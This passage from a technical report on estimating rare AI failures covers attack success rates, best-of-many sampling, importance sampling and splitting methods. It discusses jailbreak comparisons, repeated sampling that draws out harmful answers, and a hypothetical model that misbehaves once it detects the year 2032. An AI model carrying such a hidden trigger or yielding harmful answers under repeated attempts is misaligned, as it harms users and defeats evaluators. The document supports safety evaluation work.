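|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal, 1% per attempt | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
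| A tenth of goals, 10% per attempt | 1% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| A hundredth of goals, every attempt | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these models, but with 100 attempts per goal, the first appears 63 times as vulnerable as the last.

Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to wrongly flag a harmless response. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently, and the evaluator counts a goal as achieved if the grader flags any of 392 responses. A model that never fails would get an attack success rate of 32%.

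### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately ("measurement validity"). To make the quantities explicit, they ask researchers to state what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and what resources and information the attacker has.

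Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that compared two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta released in 2023. One method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, and had a success rate of 89%. The other, which optimizes text added to the prompt, had a success rate of 31%. But for the first method, the study sampled 392 responses per goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while for the second it sampled only one response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

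The difference in attempts is large enough to explain the result. If all goals were equally easy and the responses independent, a success rate of 0.56% per response would be enough to achieve 89% of goals in 392 tries. The study doesn't show that the second method is better either, since its optimization took 500 steps per goal. A fairer test would score both methods on the best of 392 responses.

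Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 responses under each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose as the sampling became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to produce a harmful response, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. This moves the model toward the first row of the table above.

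Repeated sampling alone can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. A comparison of 17 attack methods counted the best of about 50 attempts for each method but made only one attempt with each unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it reported a 31% success rate for the unmodified requests and 88% for the best attack method, with many other methods below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request, the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it beats repeated sampling of the unmodified request.

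The same comparison illustrates a failure of measurement validity. It used ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

Fiedler's study showed that a grader can be worse at judging one model than another, but the comparison can be unfair even when the grader is equally accurate on both. Suppose two models each fail half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it flags more of one model's responses as failures, both correctly and incorrectly, the measured failure rates could be 60% and 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

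### When the worst case is the right quantity

For deliberate misuse, there is a good case for measuring whether any of many attempts succeeds. Someone who needs one harmful answer will keep trying until they get it, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds describes the danger better than the average response. This is compatible with the argument by Chouldechova and colleagues, who object to comparing success rates measured with different attempt budgets but exempt red teaming that only aims to show a failure exists.

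The number of attempts should then match what a real attacker could make, and the attacker must be able to recognize a useful answer. Recognizing one may be easy. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model chose the best response, instead of the grader that decided success.

Suppose ten of the million users in the invented population are attackers, each with 100 attempts and a 1% chance of success per attempt. About six of them would succeed. Their successes would add less than 1% to the 1,000 failures that occur anyway, so the prevalence would barely change, but they could do more harm than all the other failures. If the developer blocked accounts after ten attempts, only about one attacker would succeed, so the worst reachable case depends on the whole product and not only on the model.

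### What a search needs to produce a rate

To estimate how often a failure occurs, the evaluator has to assign an importance weight to each failing input the search finds, as with unequal sampling of logged conversations. To calculate the weight, the evaluator needs to know how likely the input is under the reference distribution and how likely the search was to try it.

Ordinary red teaming provides neither number, because red teamers rarely state a reference distribution and nobody can calculate how likely a person was to think of a particular prompt. If the evaluator knows only the reference probabilities, their sum over the distinct failing inputs found is a lower bound on the failure rate. But any exact wording of a long prompt is so improbable that this bound is practically zero. The weights allow the few inputs found to represent the many similar ones that the search didn't try.

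A toy example shows how the weights work. Suppose an input has 20 letters, each equally likely to be A or B, and the model fails only when all 20 are A. The failure rate is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. A search that picks A for each letter with 90% probability produces a failure in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its draws. Each failure has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million. Multiplying the 12% by this weight gives about 0.95 in a million, the true rate. With 100 draws, the relative error is about 27%, and naive sampling would need more than 14 million draws to match that error.

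### Estimating rare outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton applied this idea to real but very small language models, with one, two and four layers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this line of work, which looks for inputs that produce a given output, from work on the rare outputs of one fixed prompt.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own study, describes a test of methods for estimating how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) is the model's top choice for what comes next. The researchers used eight input distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters. The tokens in each input were independent, so the probability of an input was the product of its tokens' probabilities. For each distribution,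 the researchers chose 256 target tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for naive sampling to find most of the targets even once.

The "true" rates are estimates from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in such a sample, so the estimates for the rarest tokens have a relative error near 50%.

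Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes the probability of each token separately. It uses gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to small changes in its input, to estimate how much each possible token *v* at position *i* raises the target's score. If *p*ᵢ(*v*) is the token's original probability and *s*ᵢ(*v*) is its average estimated effect, then the new probability is:

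*q*ᵢ(*v*) ∝ *p*ᵢ(*v*) × exp(*s*ᵢ(*v*)/*T*)

A large *T* leaves the distribution almost unchanged, and a small *T* concentrates it on the most helpful tokens. This concentration corresponds to the toy example's shift from 50% to 90%, with the model's gradients determining which letters to favor. The method works badly when the effect depends on a combination of tokens. For example, if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token looks helpful.

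Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole input *x* instead. If *M*(*x*) is the target's score on that input, the proposal distribution is:

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(*M*(*x*)/*T*)

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses gradients to suggest a replacement token, and accepts the new input *x*′ with probability:

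min(1, [*q*(*x*′) × *φ*(*x* | *x*′)] / [*q*(*x*) × *φ*(*x*′ | *x*)])

Here *φ*(*x*′ | *x*) is the chance of suggesting *x*′ from *x*. In the long run, the walk visits each input in proportion to *q*. The researchers adapted the suggestion step from an automated attack method. The procedure is similar to the search loop at the start of this section, but instead of always keeping whatever works best, as an attacker would, it sometimes accepts a worse input so that the evaluator can calculate the weights.

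### Extrapolating from the model's internal activity

Wu and Hilton also tested methods that don't have to find a failing input. The main one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, runs the model on random inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 inputs give more than 4 billion artificial combinations. The estimated probability of failure is the share of these combinations in which the target token would score highest.

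Both importance samplers did better than this method, which did better than fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. The token-by-token sampler did better than the random walk on smaller models but worse on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

This ranking depends partly on how the researchers scored the estimates. Their measure gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real evaluator wouldn't know the true rates, so couldn't make this adjustment. They found that without it, both search-based samplers often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but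 overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. It assumes that the two parts it recombines are independent, but they are uncorrelated and not necessarily independent. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of splitting, when the measure penalized underestimates heavily, but usually not when it treated both kinds of error about equally. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

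In a January 2026 follow-up, *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up the random walk by adding a quick gradient-based test that discards unpromising replacements before the full model runs. On the one-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model from 2019 that is still tiny by current standards, the estimates were far from the true rates, and generally too low, both with and without the test. Cao and colleagues suspect that the walk rarely reached inputs that produce the target.

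These results are far from giving an estimate for a deployed chatbot. ARC acknowledges that a developer could block a single worrying token, and that the harmful behavior people worry about usually takes many tokens. Real conversations also don't consist of independent tokens. ARC suggests defining the reference distribution as the output of a separate language model, which would give every prompt a known probability. The resulting rate would apply to the prompts that model writes, so the evaluator would still have to show that they resemble what users send.

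### Failure search in robotics and driving

Uesato and colleagues had earlier used a learned search to estimate failure rates for agents trained by trial and error. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, and another drove a simulated car. Each test had a random starting condition, such as the humanoid's posture or the shape of the track.

After 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell only about once every 110,000 episodes, which gave too few failures to learn from. The researchers instead trained a neural network on failures from throughout the agent's training, because earlier versions fell much more often. The network predicts the probability *f*(*x*) that the agent will fail from starting condition *x*. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions and ran the agent on the one with the highest *f*(*x*).

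| Median episodes needed to find a failure | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Search with the learned predictor | 33 | 5 |

The researchers also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the learned search. Regression tests built from old failures can be similarly inefficient at finding new ones.

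To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues replaced the search for the worst case with weighted sampling. They accepted each random starting condition with probability √*f*(*x*), ran the agent on *n* accepted ones, and calculated:

estimate = (average of √*f* over random starting conditions) × (1/*n*) × Σ *C*ᵢ / √*f*(*x*ᵢ)

*C*ᵢ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. The square root is the same as in Neyman allocation. A poor predictor again makes the estimate noisier but not biased, provided *f* is never zero where the agent can fail. In the humanoid task, the method reduced the resources needed for a reliable estimate from more than training the agent required to a practical amount.

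The method requires the final agent to fail in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If the predictor rated a new weakness as safe, this would cause the same problem as failures that a screening classifier misses. The method also requires that drawing random starting conditions take far fewer resources than testing them.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues tested self-driving cars among AI-trained vehicles that make dangerous maneuvers more often than drivers normally encounter them. According to the US National Science Foundation's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, this can reduce the necessary test miles by several orders of magnitude while keeping the test unbiased. Researchers can record how often real drivers brake hard or cut in, which gives them a basis for weighting such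 events, but they have no comparable way to get the probability of a whole conversation with a chatbot.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search can be weaker evidence of safety than it looks, even when someone tried hard to cause a failure, because the result depends on the search as well as the model. In Wu and Hilton's test, all the target tokens had true rates above zero, but the search-based samplers still often estimated a rate of exactly zero for the rarest ones.

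The rule of three doesn't apply to an adversarial search that finds no failures, because the failures could all be among inputs that weren't tried. If an evaluator tries 10,000 inputs, draws 1,000 of them at random from the reference distribution, and finds no failures, those 1,000 support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The other 9,000 don't lower that bound without an assumption about where failures occur.

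Some failures may be impossible to find by search even when their probability is easy to estimate. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular code would take more computing power than anyone has, but each code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never produce an input that convinces the model of that date, but in 2032 every user's input would. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that see only its outputs. The evidence for these methods so far comes mostly from very small models.

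An evaluator who searches for failures and finds none should report the method, the number of attempts and the attacker's access to the model. Running the same search on a model with a deliberately planted failure would show whether the search can find a known problem. If it misses the planted failure, then finding nothing in the real model is little evidence that the model is safe. Success on the planted failure makes the real result stronger evidence against failures of that kind, but not against ones that are harder to find.

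## Estimating rare outputs with importance sampling

An adversarial search looks for inputs that make a model fail, but a model can also fail on a single prompt only once in thousands of responses. The probability of failure on that prompt is its elicitation probability, *e*. The evaluator can estimate *e* by sampling the prompt thousands of times, or by taking fewer samples from a version of the model that fails more often and weighting each response to compensate. The second approach applies the earlier method for reweighting sampled inputs to the model's outputs.

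### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues ran their test of 313 harmful requests, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, on five small open models. The table compares the share of requests that received a harmful answer when the model always chose its most probable next token with the share that received at least one in 10,000 random responses:

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
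|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did at up to about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests with more samples.

False positives from the grader could explain part of the increase, but the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that they are very rare, at least on Olmo's refusals. With a constant false positive rate above about 1 in 50,000, the grader would have flagged more than 17.9% of the requests.

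### Reweighting whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a complete response *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

*P*(*y*) = *P*(*y*₁) × *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*_T | *y*₁ … *y*_(T−1))

Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful responses:

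*e* = Σ *P*(*y*) × *h*(*y*)

Now let *Q*(*y*) be the probability of the same response under the proposal distribution, here a less safe version of the model. Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*y*) changes nothing:

*e* = Σ *Q*(*y*) × [*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

But the sum is now an average over responses from the proposal, so the evaluator can draw *n* of those and calculate:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*y*ᵢ) × *P*(*y*ᵢ)/*Q*(*y*ᵢ)

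The evaluator runs the original model, called the target, only to find how probable it would have made each response that the proposal wrote.

Suppose the target starts a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and otherwise refuses. The proposal starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and after the opening both models give every continuation the same probability. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 draws are harmful, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 3%. Naive sampling would need 10 million responses to be as precise.

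The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can generate every harmful response that the target can. This shared-support condition requires *Q*(*y*) to be above zero wherever *P*(*y*) × *h*(*y*) is. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the condition usually holds, but an evaluator can accidentally break it by sampling from the proposal with a setting that discards unlikely tokens.

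The ideal proposal draws each harmful response in proportion to its probability under the target and never draws a harmless one:

*Q*(*y*) = *P*(*y*) × *h*(*y*) / *e*

Every draw is then harmful and has a weight of exactly *e*, so a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing *e*, but a good proposal approximates it by making all harmful responses more likely by about the same factor.

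### Building and choosing the proposal

Angell and colleagues create the proposal by shifting the target model's internal activations by an adjustable amount. A stronger shift produces more harmful responses, but also more responses that the target would hardly ever word that way, so the importance weights become uneven. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the proposal closer to the target.

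One way to limit the importance weights is to mix the two models' probabilities for each token. If the target contributes a share α of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 1/α. But the ratios multiply across tokens, so with α = 0.5, the weight of a 100-token response could in theory reach 2¹⁰⁰. Choosing one of the two models at random to generate each full response, and calculating *Q* from that mixture, would limit the response's total weight to 1/α.

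The other technique is switching, in which the proposal generates the first few tokens and the target generates the rest, so every later token has a ratio of 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 1,024. Switching suits refusals because the opening words often determine whether the model complies.

To choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues used to learn where failures concentrate in mathematics problems. They generate trial responses under random settings, then pick the settings with the highest score:

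score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *h*(*y*ᵢ) × ln *Q*(*y*ᵢ)

The weight *w*ᵢ corrects for the settings that produced each trial response, so the settings that score best give high probability to the harmful responses the target would be most likely to write. Scoring new settings only requires recalculating the probabilities of the existing samples. Angell and colleagues chose a single proposal using a tenth of the requests, then used that proposal for all the requests.

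### How many samples this saves

With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. The importance-sampling counts exclude the samples used to choose the proposal distribution.

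The evidence is weaker at 1 in 10,000 than at higher rates because 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average, and often none. The comparison excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained no failures, so at the lowest rates the benchmark is too high on average. At 1 in 1,000, the benchmark is better, but its 95% interval still runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000.

Importance sampling also worked for two kinds of misbehavior on harmless questions: flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts. On 20 leading questions for each, it was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattering agreement, which was rarer.

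Liu and colleagues, who developed a competing method called Weighted Ensemble, got worse results when they ran the Angell method on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, their average estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and 129% too high for illegal goods. But in two of the three categories, their version of the proposal gave harmful responses less often than the target did. On the disinformation request, 2.3% of the proposal's responses were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target's. The rerun therefore shows how the method can perform with a poor proposal, and that a good proposal isn't guaranteed.

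The elicitation probability of one prompt is also a poor predictor of the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. In a direct check on 100 requests, they drew 100 ordinary samples per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one sample was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. To estimate prevalence, an evaluator would have to repeat the procedure for a random sample of real prompts and average the results. The extra precision per prompt doesn't help if the model in the invented population fails every time on 1,000 risky conversations and never on the rest, because one response per conversation is enough to show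 whether the model fails on it.

Some of the lowest estimates also look doubtful. For another request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but after rewording it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high. The wording may really matter that much, or the proposal may have produced only harmful responses that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the more likely ones.

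### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a prompt in two forms, as direct instructions or inside a fictional story. The proposal readily gives direct instructions but almost never writes the story:

| Form of harm | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
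| Fictional story | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 |

The true elicitation probability is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, and about half of the draws from the proposal are failures. With 1,000 draws, the chance that no harmful story appears is 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%. In those runs, about 500 draws contain direct instructions, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. In the other 1% of runs, a single harmful story adds 9/1,000, and the estimate is about 0.009, or 90 times the true value. The average over all runs is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.009, or about 0.0001, so the estimator is unbiased, but almost every evaluator who used it would report a rate ten times too low.

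This problem is called undercoverage. The proposal satisfies the shared-support condition because its probability of generating the story is above zero, but that probability is so small that no practical number of draws is likely to include the story.

In a typical run, the evaluator would see no sign of this problem. All of the roughly 500 harmful responses have the same weight, so the effective sample size among failures is also about 500, and the reported 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 per 100,000. Effective sample size measures how uneven the observed weights are, so it can't reflect the large weight of a response that wasn't drawn. Checking that the weights of all draws, including harmless ones, average 1 wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the missing stories account for only 0.009% of that average, far less than its random variation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015),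 in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a similar warning about using the sample variance to judge whether an estimate has converged.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If a share *r* of the proposal's responses are failures, and *V* is the variance of the weights among those failures divided by their squared average, then:

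(relative error)² = [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *V*/*r*] / *n*

The first term is large when the proposal seldom produces failures, and the second is large when it produces them in the wrong proportions. In this example, the first term is about 1 and the second about 81,000. Although the proposal makes failures 5,000 times as common, its relative error with 1,000 draws is 900%, compared with 316% for naive sampling.

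Chatterjee and Diaconis give a rule for how many draws are enough. Let *A*(*y*) be the share of the target's failures that take the form *y*. The required number is roughly exp(*K*), where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*K* = Σ *A*(*y*) × ln[*A*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)]

Here *K* = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.00001) ≈ 10.1, which gives about 24,500 draws. A sample of that size has only about a 22% chance of including a harmful story. The rule is accurate when the logarithm of *A*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) stays close to its average, but here the logarithm has two very different values.

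Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as problems get harder, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if *n* becomes large compared with *A*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) for almost all of the target's failures. The ratio for the story is 0.9/0.00001 = 90,000, so the evaluator needs several hundred thousand draws. For naive sampling, the ratio is 1/0.0001 = 10,000 for every failure.

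Undercoverage also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a tiny story-writing model continues a prompt with toxic text. It did so 13 times in about a million ordinary samples. With the Angell method, 45% of the proposal's responses were toxic, and the effective sample size was 747, which would correspond to an error of about 4%. But over 40 runs, the standard deviation of the estimates was three times the true rate. Estimates from naive sampling with the same number of draws, 14,336, would have varied slightly less.

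In another test, Liu and colleagues changed the definition of harm after drawing the samples. A proposal built for highly toxic text estimated the rate of such text to within 3%. They then lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 12.1, or 58% too low, because the proposal rarely produced the milder text that now counted as harmful. An evaluator who widens a definition therefore has to rebuild the proposal as well as regrade the responses.

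Drawing some responses from the target limits how much worse importance sampling can be than naive sampling. If a share α of draws comes from the target and the weights account for the mixture, the expected squared error is at most about 1/α times that of naive sampling. With half the draws from the target, the relative error in the two-form example falls from 900% to about 400%. This is still worse than naive sampling, and the sample would include a harmful story only 5% of the time.

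A separate naive sample is a better check if the behavior isn't too rare. At the true rate, 30,000 ordinary responses would contain three failures on average. If the low estimate of 1 in 100,000 were correct, three or more failures would appear less than 0.4% of the time, so the evaluator would have good reason to reject it. This check is impossible for behavior that occurs once in a billion responses. The evaluator can still build several proposals in different ways and see whether they agree, but they may all miss the same form of harm.

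### Training a proposal without examples of failure

The Angell method needs examples of unsafe behavior to build the proposal and harmful responses to tune it. For a very rare event, the evaluator may have neither. Yang and colleagues introduce Iterative Unalignment, which instead trains a copy of the target to make the event more likely and uses that copy as the proposal. Training changes the model's parameters, which allows more complex changes than shifting its activations.

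A yes-or-no event gives training nothing to work with until it happens, so the method uses a substitute score that varies even among responses without the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, the score is the average log-probability the model gives that word at each step. Training maximizes:

objective = substitute score − λ × divergence from the target

The first term makes the event more common, and the second discourages the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing it. In each round, the evaluator draws 128 responses from the current copy, updates it, and raises λ if the importance weights have become too uneven. After 300 rounds, the evaluator stops training, draws new responses, and computes the weighted estimate as before.

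Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion. In 246 of them, a particular token had to appear, and the others required several tokens or a high score from a simple profanity detector. These events are artificial, but most of their true rates can be measured well. For a single token, the researchers added up the probability that the model gave it at each step, across about a million ordinary runs. Even runs in which the token never appeared contributed information, and the error was only about 1% for the rarest tokens.

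For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of naive sampling on average, including training. With 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, it took about 1,100 samples where naive sampling would have taken 92 million. That comparison used a loose standard of accuracy, requiring at least 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The method kept its 800-fold advantage at stricter standards, down to a factor of about three.

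The advantage depends on how rare the event is, because training has a fixed cost. This table covers events in which three given words appear in order within ten tokens, by the same factor-of-ten standard:

| Probability of the event | Samples, naive | Samples, Iterative Unalignment | Naive computing time ÷ total for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 in 10,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
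| 3 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 6 in 1 million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in 1 million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

At the invented population's rate of 1 in 10,000, naive sampling would take less than half as much computing time as importance sampling. Events that required all three words in any order were harder, probably because the proposal had to cover every possible order. The largest saving for these events was 11-fold.

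These experiments are good evidence that importance sampling can estimate probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, but they don't show that it can do so for harmful behavior in a current model. They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion, and the efficiency gains were generally smaller on Gemma-2. The substitute score also almost described the event itself, and there is no equally direct score for deceiving a user. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command when the event is an agent destroying data without permission. A score that is too broad wastes samples on harmless responses, while one that covers only some routes to the event causes undercoverage. In a preliminary test, errors grew as the score matched the event less closely.

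Yang and colleagues say that the effective sample size they use to adjust λ can't certify coverage. They could detect a missed route in their experiments because they knew the true rate, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know.

### Long responses and agents

Each token sampled from the proposal multiplies the importance weight by a ratio, so small differences compound. The divergence *K* is a sum over tokens, so the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with length. If each token adds 0.01 to *K*, the rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis gives roughly exp(*K*) draws, which is less than 2 for a 50-token response, about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, and about 10⁴³ for 10,000.

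Naive sampling doesn't have this problem, because when the target is its own proposal, *K* is ln(1/*e*) at any length, or about 9.2 for a probability of 1 in 10,000. A proposal that adds 0.01 to *K* per token therefore becomes worse than naive sampling after about 920 tokens, and an agent can easily write more than that in one task. Iterative Unalignment kept its advantage from 10 to 50 tokens, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about runs of many thousands.

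Reasoning models have long outputs even when their answers are short. Angell and colleagues explain that the weight must include the probability of the whole chain of reasoning as well as the answer, even if the grader reads only the answer. In conversations with several turns, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of the model's responses. If the same simulated user replies to both models, the probabilities of the user's messages cancel, and the result is a failure rate for conversations with that simulated user. The probabilities of an agent's tool outputs also cancel if the tools respond to a given action in the same way whichever model took it. Angell and colleagues describe these extensions but tested only single responses from models without separate reasoning.

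Switching between the proposal and the target seems the most promising way to handle long runs. If misbehavior begins at a few points, the evaluator could use the proposal only there and sample everything else from the target, where the importance ratios are 1. But this requires knowing where those points are, and failures that begin elsewhere would be as rare in the samples as before.

### Models with hidden probabilities

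An evaluator who can see only a model's text can't calculate the importance weights, because they depend on the probability the target would give to a response written by another model. Closed models usually don't provide this probability. Both methods also modify the target's activations or weights to create the proposal. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this.

A developer could give outsiders partial access by returning the probability of any response they submit, without releasing the model. The evaluator could then use an open model as the proposal. Angell and colleagues suggest developing methods that need only a model's output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of its response. But if the open model were unrelated to the closed one, their wording would differ at almost every token, and the closed model might hardly ever give the harmful responses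 that the open model wrote. The estimate would then probably be far too low, for the same reason as in the two-form example.

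## Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting treats a rare event as a chain of more common steps, estimates the probability of each step, and multiplies the results. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need a second distribution that produces failures often and in roughly the right proportions.

Physicists introduced the idea in the 1950s to study how particles pass through matter and what shapes polymer molecules take, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published a version called subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often a structure or machine will fail. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) mentions uses in geotechnical, aerospace, fire and nuclear engineering.

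### Keeping the most severe tenth

The method requires a severity score, a number that shows how close each case came to failure. For a building in an earthquake, this could be how far the structure bends. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, describe the procedure, here with 1,000 cases per level:

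1. Draw 1,000 cases at random from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Keep the 100 most severe, and set the first level just below the lowest score among them.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 cases to generate 900 more that are also above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000, raising the level each time, until at least a tenth of the cases are failures.
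5. Multiply the shares from all the steps.

The last step works because every failure also lies above all the lower levels:

*p* = P(above level 1) × P(above level 2 | above level 1) × … × P(failure | above last level)

Suppose it takes four levels before failures become common, and 300 of the last 1,000 cases are failures:

| Step | New evaluations | Share that continues | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
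| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 900 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

The estimate is 3 in 100,000, from 4,600 evaluations. If all the samples were independent, a step with probability *p* and *N* samples would have a squared relative error of (1 − *p*)/(*Np*), and the squared errors of the steps would approximately add. Their sum is 4 × 0.9/100 + 0.7/300 ≈ 0.038, which gives a relative error of about 20%. Naive sampling would need roughly 870,000 evaluations to reach the same relative error.

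The advantage over naive sampling grows quickly as the event becomes rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability takes only one more level. With nine levels, 8,200 evaluations would be enough to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion with an error of about 28%, while naive sampling would need about 12 billion.

### Why the real error is larger

The 900 new cases at each level are not independent. To generate one, the evaluator proposes a small change to a surviving case and accepts it with probability min(1, P(new)/P(old)), where P is the reference distribution. If the change is rejected, or the new case scores below the level, the old case is counted again. The resulting sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current case. In the long run, the chain visits cases above the level in proportion to their probability under P, but ten successive cases descended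 from one survivor tend to be similar. Zuev and colleagues explain that large changes often fail and leave many repeats, while small ones produce near-copies.

*Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) gives the usual correction for a single step:

(relative error)² = [(1 − *p*)/(*Np*)] × (1 + γ)

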